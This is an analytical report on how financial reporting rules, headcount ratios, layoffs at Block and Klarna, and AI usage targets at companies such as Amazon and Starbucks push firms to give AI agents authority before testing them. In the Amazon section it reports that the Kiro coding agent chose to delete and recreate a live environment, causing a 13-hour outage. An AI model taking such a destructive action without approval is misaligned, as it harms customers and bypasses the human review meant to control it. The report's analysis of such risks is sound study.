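Opponents include large investors as well as individuals. The Council of Institutional Investors' (CII) *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) argues that quarterly reports benefit companies and markets as well as investors. Shadow SEC (2026), a group that comments on the regulator's work, points out that American companies have no general duty to announce important news as soon as they have it, so their regular reports matter more. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR, 2026) argues that less frequent reports may not reduce short-termism, since any that exists probably results from a mixture of market forces.

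The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) published criticism by a group of accounting professors, who argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page by campaigners against the plan, reports that SEC Chairman Atkins attributed the letters to a misunderstanding and intends to go ahead. A former SEC enforcement accountant told Almazora that the one-sided response makes a legal challenge more likely if he goes ahead.

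### Whether half-yearly reports would slow delegation

The law firm Orrick's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Semiannual Reporting by Reporting Companies* (2026) explains that the proposal leaves earnings releases, investor calls and guidance to each company. The SEC expects some companies, which it calls hybrid reporters, to file half-yearly but keep announcing results every quarter. If the retailer became one, a manager 3 cents short of the March forecast could still close the gap by removing the approvals. The SEC accepts that executive pay and earnings guidance may contribute more to short-termism than the reporting cycle does.

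If forecasts and guidance stay quarterly, the reporting change would probably not slow delegation, and it might weaken a check on it. Form 10-Q requires companies to disclose material changes in their financial controls, and most must also update their list of risks. Letting an agent make payments that used to need a clerk's approval could count as such a change if the sums were large enough. A hybrid reporter that gave an agent this authority in July could wait until the following year's annual report to disclose it, instead of disclosing it in November, while its managers still faced the same quarterly target. The loss of disclosure might be small, since many companies would not consider an agent's refund limit material.

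The effect could be different at companies that stopped publishing quarterly figures. If the retailer did this, it could spend $8m on training and data conversion in the first quarter and offset some of it with second-quarter savings before investors saw either figure. Its managers would have less reason to postpone the project. They would still be tempted to skip a long test, because removing the approvals in January would add $9m to the adjusted half-year result. A year-long test would keep such gains out of two half-yearly results in a row.

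Few large companies seem likely to go that far soon. Many have loan contracts that require quarterly figures, and investors compare each company with its rivals. Michele Kloeppel, a lawyer quoted in Governance Intelligence's *Disclosure shake-up*, expects companies to hesitate until their peers switch. The companies most likely to switch are small ones and drug developers without revenue, whose investors care more about clinical trials than quarterly profit. By Stein's reasoning, managers at these companies already have the least to gain from inflating earnings.

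A board that wants to reduce the pressure can already stop giving quarterly guidance. Analysts would still publish forecasts, and investors could still compare them with the earnings in the company's Form 10-Q. The SEC's proposal would let the company stop filing that form, but quarterly earnings would go unpublished only if the company also stopped issuing its quarterly earnings release.

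## Headcount measures and the stock market

Investors also compare companies by how much they earn per employee. This is a headcount measure, meaning any performance figure that uses the number of employees or the wage bill. Such a measure improves as soon as staff leave, even in a quarter when severance pay causes a loss. A chief executive can therefore improve the figure by December by cutting jobs, whether or not AI agents are ready to do the work.

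### Three ratios and the costs they omit

Revenue per employee is a year's revenue divided by the number of staff. A company with $1bn of revenue and 2,000 staff has revenue per employee of $500,000. If it cuts 800 staff and its revenue stays the same, the figure rises to $833,000.

The company may have gained nothing. Suppose each employee costs $100,000 a year, so the cut saves $80m. The company then spends $50m on contractors who do part of the work and $30m on computing for AI agents that do the rest. Its output, total costs and profit are the same as before.

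Gross profit per employee replaces revenue with gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of what the company sells. This suits payments companies, because much of their revenue goes to banks and card networks as fees. But the measure ignores most of what a company spends on office staff, software development and internal computing, because that spending comes out of gross profit.

Tim Walsh, who runs the American arm of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, prefers a third measure, the labour cost margin. He looks at the mix of labour and technology in each client project and expects labour's share of the cost to fall (Lichtenberg, 2026, *CEOs are using one number in the AI age*). Walsh gives no formula, but a simple version is the share of revenue left after paying staff.

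The table applies all three measures to the invented company. It assumes a gross profit of $600m, an operating profit of $100m, and accounts in which the contractors and computing are neither staff costs nor direct costs of sales.

| Measure | Before the cut | After the cut | Costs it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | $500,000 | $833,000 | All costs |
| Gross profit per employee | $300,000 | $500,000 | Operating costs, including wages and internal computing |
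| Labour cost margin | 80% | 88% | Contractors and computing |
| Operating profit | $100m | $100m | None of these |

Walsh also asks what each project costs in total, which would expose the problem. A board that looks only at the margin would see it improve by eight percentage points. All three ratios also get worse when a company pays an employee to recheck an agent's refunds.

The company could also reach $833,000 of revenue per employee without cutting anyone, by raising its revenue by two-thirds to $1.67bn. In *CEOs Say AI Gives Them Only Two Options*, Landymore quotes Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, as saying that a company can use AI to save money by cutting staff, or keep about the same number of people and do more. Spotify says it is doing the latter. Most companies need years to grow by two-thirds but only weeks to lay people off, so a manager with a short time horizon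 has a reason to prefer layoffs.

In a KPMG survey of 100 chief executives of large American companies, 55% said AI would lead them to hire more over the next year. Walsh still agreed that every chief executive is under pressure to improve the labour cost margin.

### Whether the agent or the staffing target comes first

Job cuts and delegation to AI agents often happen together, but either can cause the other. Delegation causes the cuts when, for example, a retailer tests its refund agent, lets it pay small refunds without approval, and then cuts clerks' jobs because the agent has made them unnecessary.

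In the other sequence, the staffing target comes first. Suppose the retailer's six clerks are still checking all 12,000 refunds a month when head office tells the head of customer service to cut two of their jobs by June. The remaining four clerks can check about 8,000 refunds carefully. The other 4,000 must wait, be checked hastily, or be paid without a clerk's approval. Customers won't tolerate a growing queue, so the agent gains real authority over a third of refunds, though nobody has decided it is reliable enough.

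The company's accounts would look much the same in both cases, with fewer staff and more spending on AI. The order of events is more informative, especially whether the company tested the agent on the work before deciding how many jobs to cut. Even that can be ambiguous, because a company may set a target first and sincerely believe its agents will be ready in time.

### Block's explanation for its cuts

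Block owns the payments services Square and Cash App. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. Dorsey told shareholders that the business was strong and that a much smaller team, using the AI tools Block was building, could do more and do it better.

In *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, said the company had been using its own AI agent, Goose, for about 18 months and that output per engineer had risen 40% since September. One credit risk model that used to take a full quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time. Ahuja said top management set no percentage target for the job cuts. Managers planned them from the bottom up, based on what was needed to keep the platforms reliable, preserve compliance and risk controls,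 and continue developing products.

Ahuja cited Block's gross profit per employee in response to people who thought the company was just correcting years of excessive hiring. Estrada (2026), in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*, reports that this was about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1m in 2025. It would reach about $2m in 2026 if Block met its financial targets.

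Most of that last increase comes from the smaller headcount. Going from 10,000 employees to 6,000 would raise the ratio from $1m to $1.67m with no growth in gross profit, and the 18% growth that Block was forecasting would supply the rest. The ratio would rise by the same amount whether AI had made the 4,000 people unnecessary or they had never been needed, so it can't show which was true.

Block wanted fewer staff before it had an AI agent. In late 2023, Dorsey told its 13,000 employees that the company had grown far faster than its business. Block says it began developing its agent, Goose, in early 2024. By November 2024, according to Fortune (2024), Dorsey had strictly capped hiring and headcount and carried out several rounds of layoffs. Bloomberg Law's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share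 price lagged.

Block was also under pressure to meet a financial target. Its shares fell nearly 10% in after-hours trading when its third-quarter 2025 results missed forecasts, according to Fintool, a financial data service. That November, Block told investors it aimed to reach the "Rule of 40" by 2026, meaning its gross profit growth and adjusted operating margin, both in percent, would add up to at least 40. Block expects the February cuts to save $800m to $900m a year. With gross profit of about $12bn, that would add roughly seven points to the total.

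Dorsey accepts that Block hired too many people during the pandemic, but says this explanation leaves out the company's expansion into lending and banking and its efforts to become more efficient. The size of the cut gives his account some support. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of staff were at risk. The earlier efficiency drive could explain a cut of up to 10%, but a 40% cut suggests that Block's leaders had also become more confident, either in what AI could do or in how investors would respond.

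### What has happened at Block since

Block's May 2026 shareholder letter describes an agent's authority in rare detail. An internal system called Builderbot was making 15% of changes to the company's live software almost autonomously, and people stepped in only to decide whether to release them. Formally, this is the second rung of the ladder, where the agent acts after approval.

The staff who approve those changes have less time for each one. Code changes per engineer had risen to more than 2.5 times their January level, so an engineer working the same hours could give each change at most 40% as much attention. Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes, which may make up for this. Block reported that the rate of incidents after a code change was more than 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, and that it kept falling in the two months after the cuts.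 This is good evidence against a quick fall in software quality, although it comes from Block and doesn't cover customer service or lending. The figures also come from a letter written in May, too early to include failures that take a year to surface.

In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing products faster with nearly half its staff gone and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

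Block's adjusted operating income reached $923m in the third quarter, up from $480m a year earlier, and the company now expects a gross profit of $12.63bn for the year (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). With 6,000 employees, gross profit would be about $2.1m per employee.

AI may have had little to do with much of this improvement. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App. Block's losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables also rose by 65.6%, to $601.7m. That increase of about $238m was equal to roughly two-fifths of the increase in gross profit. Block deducts these losses after gross profit, so gross profit per employee does not account for them. A manager judged only on this ratio would get full credit for a new loan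 even if the borrower defaulted.

Spending has fallen much less than headcount. Block spent $636m on product development in the third quarter, 11% less than a year earlier, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Block may have cut jobs mainly in other departments, or it may have spent part of the savings on computing and higher pay, as in the invented company.

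On November 4, the day after those results, Block told more staff they were losing their jobs. In February, Dorsey had argued for a single large cut, saying that repeated rounds damage morale and trust. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, lists customer operations and risk operations among the affected teams. The internal message mentioned better tools for routine tasks but not AI. Block hasn't disclosed how many jobs it cut. Risk staff normally help a payments company catch an agent's mistakes, so these cuts could matter more for safety than a larger cut in marketing.

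### Klarna's hiring freeze and its return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments and lending company, reduced its workforce more gradually. It stopped most hiring in late 2023, and a year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said headcount had fallen from about 4,500 to 3,500 because it was not replacing people who left.

In February 2024, Klarna said its new AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. By Klarna's account, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, satisfied customers as well as they did and cut the average time to solve a problem from 11 minutes to under two. Klarna expected it to add $40m to that year's profit. The assistant's tasks included refunds and returns, but the conversation count doesn't show how many refunds it could pay without a person's approval.

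*'AI Won't Take Your Job' and Other Things CEOs Say* (Zepeda, 2026) gives a harsher account, in which Klarna cut 700 customer service roles, saw quality decline and began hiring again. The claim about job cuts goes too far, because 700 was Klarna's estimate of how much work the assistant did, not the number of people it had dismissed. But Siemiatkowski did tell Bloomberg in May 2025 that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people to work remotely and on demand, so that customers could always reach a human.

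Siemiatkowski describes something close to the multitask problem. Klarna could count conversations, minutes and dollars from the first month, but harm to customers' loyalty takes longer to appear. The reversal also shows that a company can sometimes reverse early delegation. Klarna bought most of its customer service from outside contractors, who probably still had trained people available. A company that had dismissed its own specialists might have found it harder to go back.

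In 2025, Klarna reported that its revenue per employee was approaching $1m. The contractors don't count as employees, so replacing them with an AI assistant or bringing them back doesn't change that ratio. Most of the increase came from the hiring freeze and revenue growth. An investor who used the ratio to measure how much work Klarna had given to AI would have missed the department where AI had changed the most.

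### Gartner's survey of 350 executives

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1bn that were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technologies. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Reductions were nearly as common among companies with a higher return on these technologies as among those with modest gains or losses.

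Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, concluded that job cuts can free up money but don't create a return. She said many chief executives use layoffs to show quick results from AI, and that the companies with better returns invest in the skills and roles people need to guide autonomous systems.

The survey is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. Gartner published it in May 2026 but carried it out in the third quarter of 2025, so it describes companies using much less capable agents than today's. Its sample includes companies that used only older forms of automation. Gartner doesn't say in its announcement that AI caused the reductions, and large companies cut jobs for many reasons. The executives also reported the return on the technology, which can differ from the cuts' effect on the whole company's profit.

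Zepeda describes the finding as a comparison between the companies that cut the most staff and those that cut the least. Gartner's announcement compares how common cuts were, not how large they were. If 80% of successful companies cut 2% of their staff and 80% of unsuccessful ones cut 20%, Gartner's comparison would show no difference between the two groups.

Even so, the result is evidence against using job cuts as a sign that agents are working. If companies where the technology fails cut jobs as often as companies where it succeeds, a board can learn very little about an agent's reliability from the cuts.

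### Whether share prices reward the cuts

Managers might still cut jobs to raise the share price. Block's share price rose after it announced job cuts in February. Kurtenbach (2026) reported a gain of more than 20% before the market opened the next morning, and Fortune (2026) reported one of nearly 18% during the day. Other chief executives would have noticed. But Block had raised its 2026 forecast at the same time, and now expected profit to grow by 54%. That forecast depended partly on the cuts and partly on growth in the business, so the rise in the share price isn't a measure of what investors thought of the cuts alone.

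In November, Block's shares gained 15.3% on the day it told staff about the new cuts, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026), a Slovak market report. The company had published its results and raised its outlook the evening before, and SmartArena cautions against attributing the gain to any single event.

Other companies have done much worse. CNBC analyzed 23 S&P 500 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, according to the business newsletter Briefs. On May 15, 2026, shares in 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25% on average. Salesforce was down about 32% and Nike about 35%.

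This doesn't show that investors punish such cuts. If each company's shares were equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time. The average loss also covers only the companies whose shares fell. If the other ten had gained 32.5% on average, the group as a whole would have broken even. However, the market was reaching record highs, so a company whose shares held steady would have done worse than the market.

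CNBC's comparison also covers everything that happened in the months after each announcement. An event study tries to remove such influences by looking at a few days around the announcement and subtracting the return that the market's movement would predict. For a share with return $R$ on a day when the market returns $R_m$, the abnormal return is

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the share's earlier behaviour. If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. Researchers average this figure over many companies, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. They usually exclude cases like Block's, where the company published its results at the same time.

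Event studies of ordinary layoffs give managers little reason to expect that announcing them will raise the share price. The economist Kevin Hallock found in 1998 that the shares of large American companies fell slightly, on average, when they announced layoffs. Chief executives whose companies had announced layoffs earned more the following year, but the difference disappeared once Hallock controlled for company size and other factors. Hallock and Henry Farber later found that the market's response to layoff announcements became less negative between 1970 and 1999. Investors may respond differently to cuts that a company links to AI, because these announcements contain news about its technology as well as its costs.

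A manager may pursue a stock-market reward even if it doesn't exist on average, because one jump of nearly 18% is easier to remember than a dozen slow declines. An executive whose shares vest the following week can sell before a slow decline, and an executive paid in options may welcome an uncertain market response.

Stein's model of earnings suggests another possibility. If investors already expect every company to cut staff because of AI, a cut brings no gain, but a chief executive would still feel pressure to make one because a company that keeps its staff may look as if its AI doesn't work. CNBC's figures can't rule this out, because they contain no comparison with similar companies that kept their staff.

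Firms also benefit directly from a lower wage bill. Block recorded $495m in restructuring charges through September, and the savings it expects would cover that in about seven months. A chief executive confident of such savings could approve the cuts without expecting the share price to rise.

### Cuts that companies only attribute to AI

Another weakness of the evidence from job cuts is that many companies may credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) describes this practice, known as AI washing, as a way to present cost-cutting to investors as part of an AI strategy. It also cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that technology executives do this. *Over half of S&P 500 firms saw stock drops after AI-related layoffs* (2026), a summary on the investing platform Pluang of an article by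 CNBC, says that experts attributed many of the layoffs to cost-cutting rather than clear productivity gains.

Layoff announcements may overstate how much authority AI agents received. Companies cited AI in announcing more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025, according to a survey that Landymore mentions, but the label covers very different events. Nike, for example, cut nearly 800 distribution workers and cited automation at its American centres. A conveyor system can replace warehouse workers without making any decision that a person used to approve. Salesforce credited its Agentforce software when it cut 4,000 support jobs. That is closer to delegation, but Salesforce sells Agentforce and gains when customers believe that it can replace staff.

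Even Block gave more than one reason for its 4,000 cuts. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish news article, reports that Dorsey also said the chain of command slowed the flow of information and that Block wanted a model with fewer bosses. When a company removes a layer of managers, some of their authority may pass to other employees rather than to software. Mixed motives would also make it hard to enforce a law requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI.

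Suppose the invented company credits AI with all 800 of its job cuts, but 500 of those people had too little to do, colleagues take over the work of 200, and agents take over the work of only 100. Counting all 800 cuts as delegation to agents would overstate that delegation eightfold. Job cuts are therefore poor evidence of how much authority agents hold. The second-rung approvals in Block's software are better evidence than the size of its layoffs.

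The objection is weaker as a reason not to worry. The staff who took over the work of 200 colleagues have less time to check what the agents do, and may soon start approving the agents' proposals without reading them. When the workload becomes unmanageable, their manager can ask for new staff or let the agents act without approval. If the chief executive has told investors that AI made the 800 jobs unnecessary, asking for new staff means contradicting the chief executive.

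## AI usage targets for staff and managers

A chief executive who has told investors that AI is replacing jobs has a reason to want the remaining staff to be seen using it. Very few companies tie top executives' pay to an AI metric, but some now count how often ordinary employees use AI and rank, pay or fine them based on the count. These usage targets apply to engineers and department heads, who often decide which actions an AI agent may take without approval.

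### How an ambition becomes a count

Suppose a chief executive announces that the company will "put AI at the centre of everything". Each department head then needs something to report by the end of the quarter. AI's contribution to profit is hard to isolate, but the software already counts queries, weekly users and tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process and suppliers charge for). The department head picks one of these counts because it is available every week for free.

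Like the survey figures on AI use, these counts do not measure authority. A clerk who asks a chat assistant 200 questions a month gives it no authority. But the easiest way to raise some counts is to give an agent more authority.

| What the target counts | A cheap way to raise it | Likely effect on an agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | Open the tool once a week | None |
| Queries to a chat assistant | Ask the same question again | None |
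| Tokens | Give an agent long tasks and let it run | Rises if staff turn off approvals to keep it running |
| AI-assisted changes released | Get changes through review faster | Rises if reviewers stop reading |

Skipping approvals is often the easiest way to use an agent more. Suppose an engineer takes five minutes to describe a task to a coding agent, which then asks for approval 20 times, at 30 seconds each. The approvals raise the engineer's time on the task from five minutes to 15. If the engineer's manager expects 40 such tasks a week, they raise the weekly total from three hours and 20 minutes to ten hours. The engineer may well switch them off, even though nobody has found out whether the agent is reliable.

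A target of one task a week would take the same engineer only 15 minutes with every approval in place, so it gives almost no reason to remove them. The pressure to remove approvals therefore depends on how demanding the target is. A leaderboard creates more of this pressure than a fixed target, because employees never reach a level of use where they can stop competing.

### The 200-query rule at a medical-device company

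The best evidence on how staff respond to a usage target comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a University of Hong Kong study of a Chinese medical-device company. The company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees on March 1, 2025. The assistant searched technical documents, customer records and regulatory material. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes, compared with 40 to 60 by hand.

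After a month, only 14.8% of employees had submitted a query to the assistant, so the chief executive's office ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had used the assistant at least once.

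Many of those who did use it were filling a quota. In 12% of the monthly records with any use, the employee had submitted exactly 200 queries, and in 95% the employee had submitted no more than 220. Employees submitted about 3% of the month's queries on each workday in the first half of the month, but 7% to 8% on each of the last few workdays. Gong and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether each query related to the employee's work, and found that 31% were personal, off-task or exact repeats of a query the same person had already made that month. On a sample of 1,000 queries, the model's judgements agreed closely with those of human readers.

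In July the company halved the target to 100, after branches complained that 200 took too much time. Head office had not looked at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as binding while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to the new target in July, eight did so later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the 200-query target in December.

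This confusion let Gong and colleagues estimate the effect of the lower target with difference-in-differences, the method that Kraft and colleagues used to study reporting frequency:

$$Y_{ijt} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta\,\text{LowerTarget}_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the outcome for employee $i$ in branch $j$ in month $t$, such as the number of queries. The term $\alpha_i$ removes lasting differences between employees, and $\lambda_t$ removes anything that affected the whole company in a given month. $\text{LowerTarget}_{jt}$ is 1 once the branch has switched and 0 before, so $\beta$ is the average effect of switching. The term $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the unexplained remainder.

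| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (30% of the average) | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% | About +1% to +15% |

About 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. The fall in other work-related queries was too small to distinguish from chance, although the interval doesn't rule out a loss of 14 a month. The most job-specific queries increased by 11.5 a month. Wasteful queries fell even among employees who had tried the assistant before the company required it, so the 200-query target had led these early users to submit unnecessary queries too.

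The comparison is fair only if the branches that switched would otherwise have changed in the same way as the others. A branch that acts quickly on a memo might also be better run in other ways. Gong and colleagues found that the two groups had similar staff and similar earlier AI use, that these traits did not predict when a branch switched, and that trends before the switch were similar. When they shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, the estimated effects were rarely as large as those with the real dates.

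The sales result is the least certain. It covers just over 500 sales employees in eight branches, though it did not depend on any single branch. The effect also looks large for the amount of time involved. In the same data, each additional wasteful query in a month was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. Sales staff submitted about 28 fewer wasteful queries under the lower target, which would account for a rise of only 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated effect. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff may also have used the assistant for better purposes, or spent less time at the end of the month catching up on queries instead of selling, but they couldn't separate these explanations. The true effect may also be nearer the bottom of the interval.

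The study can't establish what the original mandate achieved, because the company imposed it on every branch at once and some employees would probably have tried a month-old tool anyway. The study also doesn't identify the best target. A target of 100 did better than one of 200 at this company, but 50 might have done better than either, or given people too little practice to learn anything.

The study's main limitation is that it measures how employees gamed their use of an assistant, not how much authority an agent had. The assistant only answered questions, so an employee who asked it the same thing twice wasted a minute but changed nothing in the company's records. Employees who pad their usage numbers with an agent give it tasks to carry out, and even a pointless task can have real effects if the agent has access to live systems.

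### Amazon's usage goal and the Kiro interruption

Amazon has had a usage target and well-publicised accidents involving AI tools. It released its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025 and sells it to other companies by subscription. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a November memo in which Amazon steered its engineers towards Kiro and told them that their feedback helped to improve it. Amazon could therefore gain from its engineers' heavy use of Kiro even when the tool did not help them with their work. Leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

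In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, use to track their cloud spending failed for 13 hours in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, an AWS AI coding agent, make changes, and that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's report that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

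Amazon replied the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, that only one service was affected, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also said that Kiro requests authorisation before each action by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It denied that a second event had affected AWS.

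Both accounts of the December event could be true. Giving an agent a role with too many permissions delegates authority to it, because the role determines what the agent can do without approval. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But a company may tolerate broad permissions for experienced engineers because they are very unlikely to delete a live system to fix a small problem. When an agent inherits those permissions, the company also relies on it to show the same restraint.

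The reports do not show that the usage goal caused the accident. An engineer could meet a weekly goal with one small, carefully approved task, and the reports don't explain why this engineer chose Kiro or why the permissions were so broad. Convenience could explain both. Amazon has also said it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. A single interruption can't establish a link between the goal and accidents, but Amazon could test for one by checking whether teams under more pressure to meet the goal gave Kiro wider permissions and had more incidents per change than other teams.

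The interruption led Amazon, within about two months, to make peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. This moved some changes back on the ladder, from acting alone to acting after approval. Amazon was still encouraging staff to use the tools at the time.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site then had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one in which customers couldn't check out for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that listed among the contributing factors "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting.

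Amazon disputes the link. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool only made a suggestion, which is the lowest rung of the ladder, and the engineer kept the formal authority to ignore it. A rule requiring people to approve an agent's actions would not have helped, because a person took the action.

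The note is better evidence of early delegation than the December interruption because it describes a general pattern of use growing faster than safeguards, but it doesn't identify the usage goal as the reason. Engineers at Amazon had also told the Financial Times that job cuts were leaving them with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon denies. Usage goals, smaller teams and new tools arrived within the same few months, so the incidents can't be used to separate their effects.

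Accounts of Amazon's new review rules also conflict. The Financial Times reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's technology, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV describes temporary practices that added "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 of the most important retail systems, as part of a 90-day reset. It also reports that AI had let engineers ship more code, which caused problems for the usual review process. A usage target can therefore weaken review by increasing the amount of code, even if nobody removes an approval requirement.

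### What Amazon has changed since

On May 29, 2026, Amazon closed KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored employees by their AI activity. Some employees had given agents pointless tasks to climb it, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon said that a group of employees had built the leaderboard informally and it was never meant to promote use for its own sake. This case bears more directly on the risks of giving agents authority than the padding in the Hong Kong study does, because the employees gave agents tasks instead of asking them questions. The reports mention higher computing costs but no accidents.

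The Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* reports that Amazon replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", a measure of the AI-assisted code it releases. Pointless tasks no longer raise an engineer's score, because they produce nothing to release. But the new measure may give engineers more reason to rush changes through review, where a person can still stop a bad one. Counting releases is safer if the scorecard also counts the incidents that follow them.

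Amazon went further on October 27, when Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced a revised guideline for software engineers that puts outcomes ahead of the choice of tools. According to Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, the memo describes token use and adoption rates as deeply flawed measures. It asks engineers whose work does not benefit from AI to document why and tell their manager, and calls such a result "a finding, not a failing".

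Neely points out that the same memo recommends watching the tenth percentile of adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools, and warns that individuals who don't adopt them are falling behind. Some team will always be at the bottom of the list, however much AI the company uses. A manager who tries an agent and honestly reports that it isn't ready may end up there with managers who never tried it. Amazon reports that its usage counts correlate well with the results it cares about, but such a correlation can weaken once people's careers depend on the count. At the medical-device company, nearly a third of the queries behind the official figure had no apparent value.

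The 80% goal was still in place when the leaderboard closed, and it is unclear whether it still applies under the new guideline. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) reports that Amazon still considers usage counts useful signals but warns that making them targets may add cost or complexity.

### Bonuses and promotions tied to AI use

Starbucks bases a quarter of the bonus for most of its technology staff on department-wide goals that include AI adoption, according to an internal document described by Bloomberg. Half depends on company results and the remaining quarter on individual performance. The company counts how many of its priority initiatives use AI. Separately, its software developers must use an AI assistant several times a week to meet adoption targets.

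An individual developer has little money at stake. If a developer's bonus were a hypothetical $20,000, the department's goals would determine $5,000 of it, and AI adoption is only one of those goals. A single developer can also barely change the department's result. The weekly rule probably influences developers more, and they can easily meet it without giving an agent any authority.

The head of the department is in a different position, because that person can decide which initiatives will use AI. Counting initiatives rewards adding AI to a project whether or not the project needs it. But the same quarter of the bonus also depends on other measures, such as how well ordering and payment work in the Starbucks app. If an agent's error broke the app, the department could lose on one goal what it had gained on the other. Despite its enthusiasm for adoption, Starbucks also recently withdrew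 an AI system for counting stock in its shops.

Pay and promotion rules of this kind have spread in finance. In October 2026 the recruitment firm Selby Jennings published a survey of 500 finance executives (KSL, *Wall Street firms tie bonuses, promotions to AI skills, survey finds*). Nearly a quarter of firms tied raises, bonuses or promotions to employees' proficiency with AI, and another 30% required staff to disclose their use of AI tools in formal performance reviews. About 42% had formal criteria for judging AI skills. *A quarter of financial firms tie pay and promotions to AI proficiency* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the practice was more common among financial technology companies and smaller firms.

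A bank that rewards proficiency with AI doesn't necessarily reward greater use. It could define proficiency as knowing when to distrust an agent, which would favour caution, or as the number of tasks an employee has automated. An executive at Selby Jennings said there was no established formula yet for how much pay depends on AI. Outside finance, such rewards may be less common. EconoTimes' *Payscale Survey Finds 55% of Organizations Made No AI Pay Changes* (2026) describes a mostly American survey with 3,413 responses, in which 61% of organisations had added AI skills to existing jobs but 55% had made no pay adjustment for them.

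### When a target helps, and what to reward instead

The argument for usage targets is that people put off learning a new tool even when it would help them. Learning takes time now, while much of the benefit comes later or goes to their employer. Some also fear that showing what AI can do will endanger their jobs. The medical-device company had a tool that could save a salesperson half an hour on each hospital visit, but only about one employee in seven used it until the company made it compulsory. A modest target can therefore correct delays caused by short time horizons.

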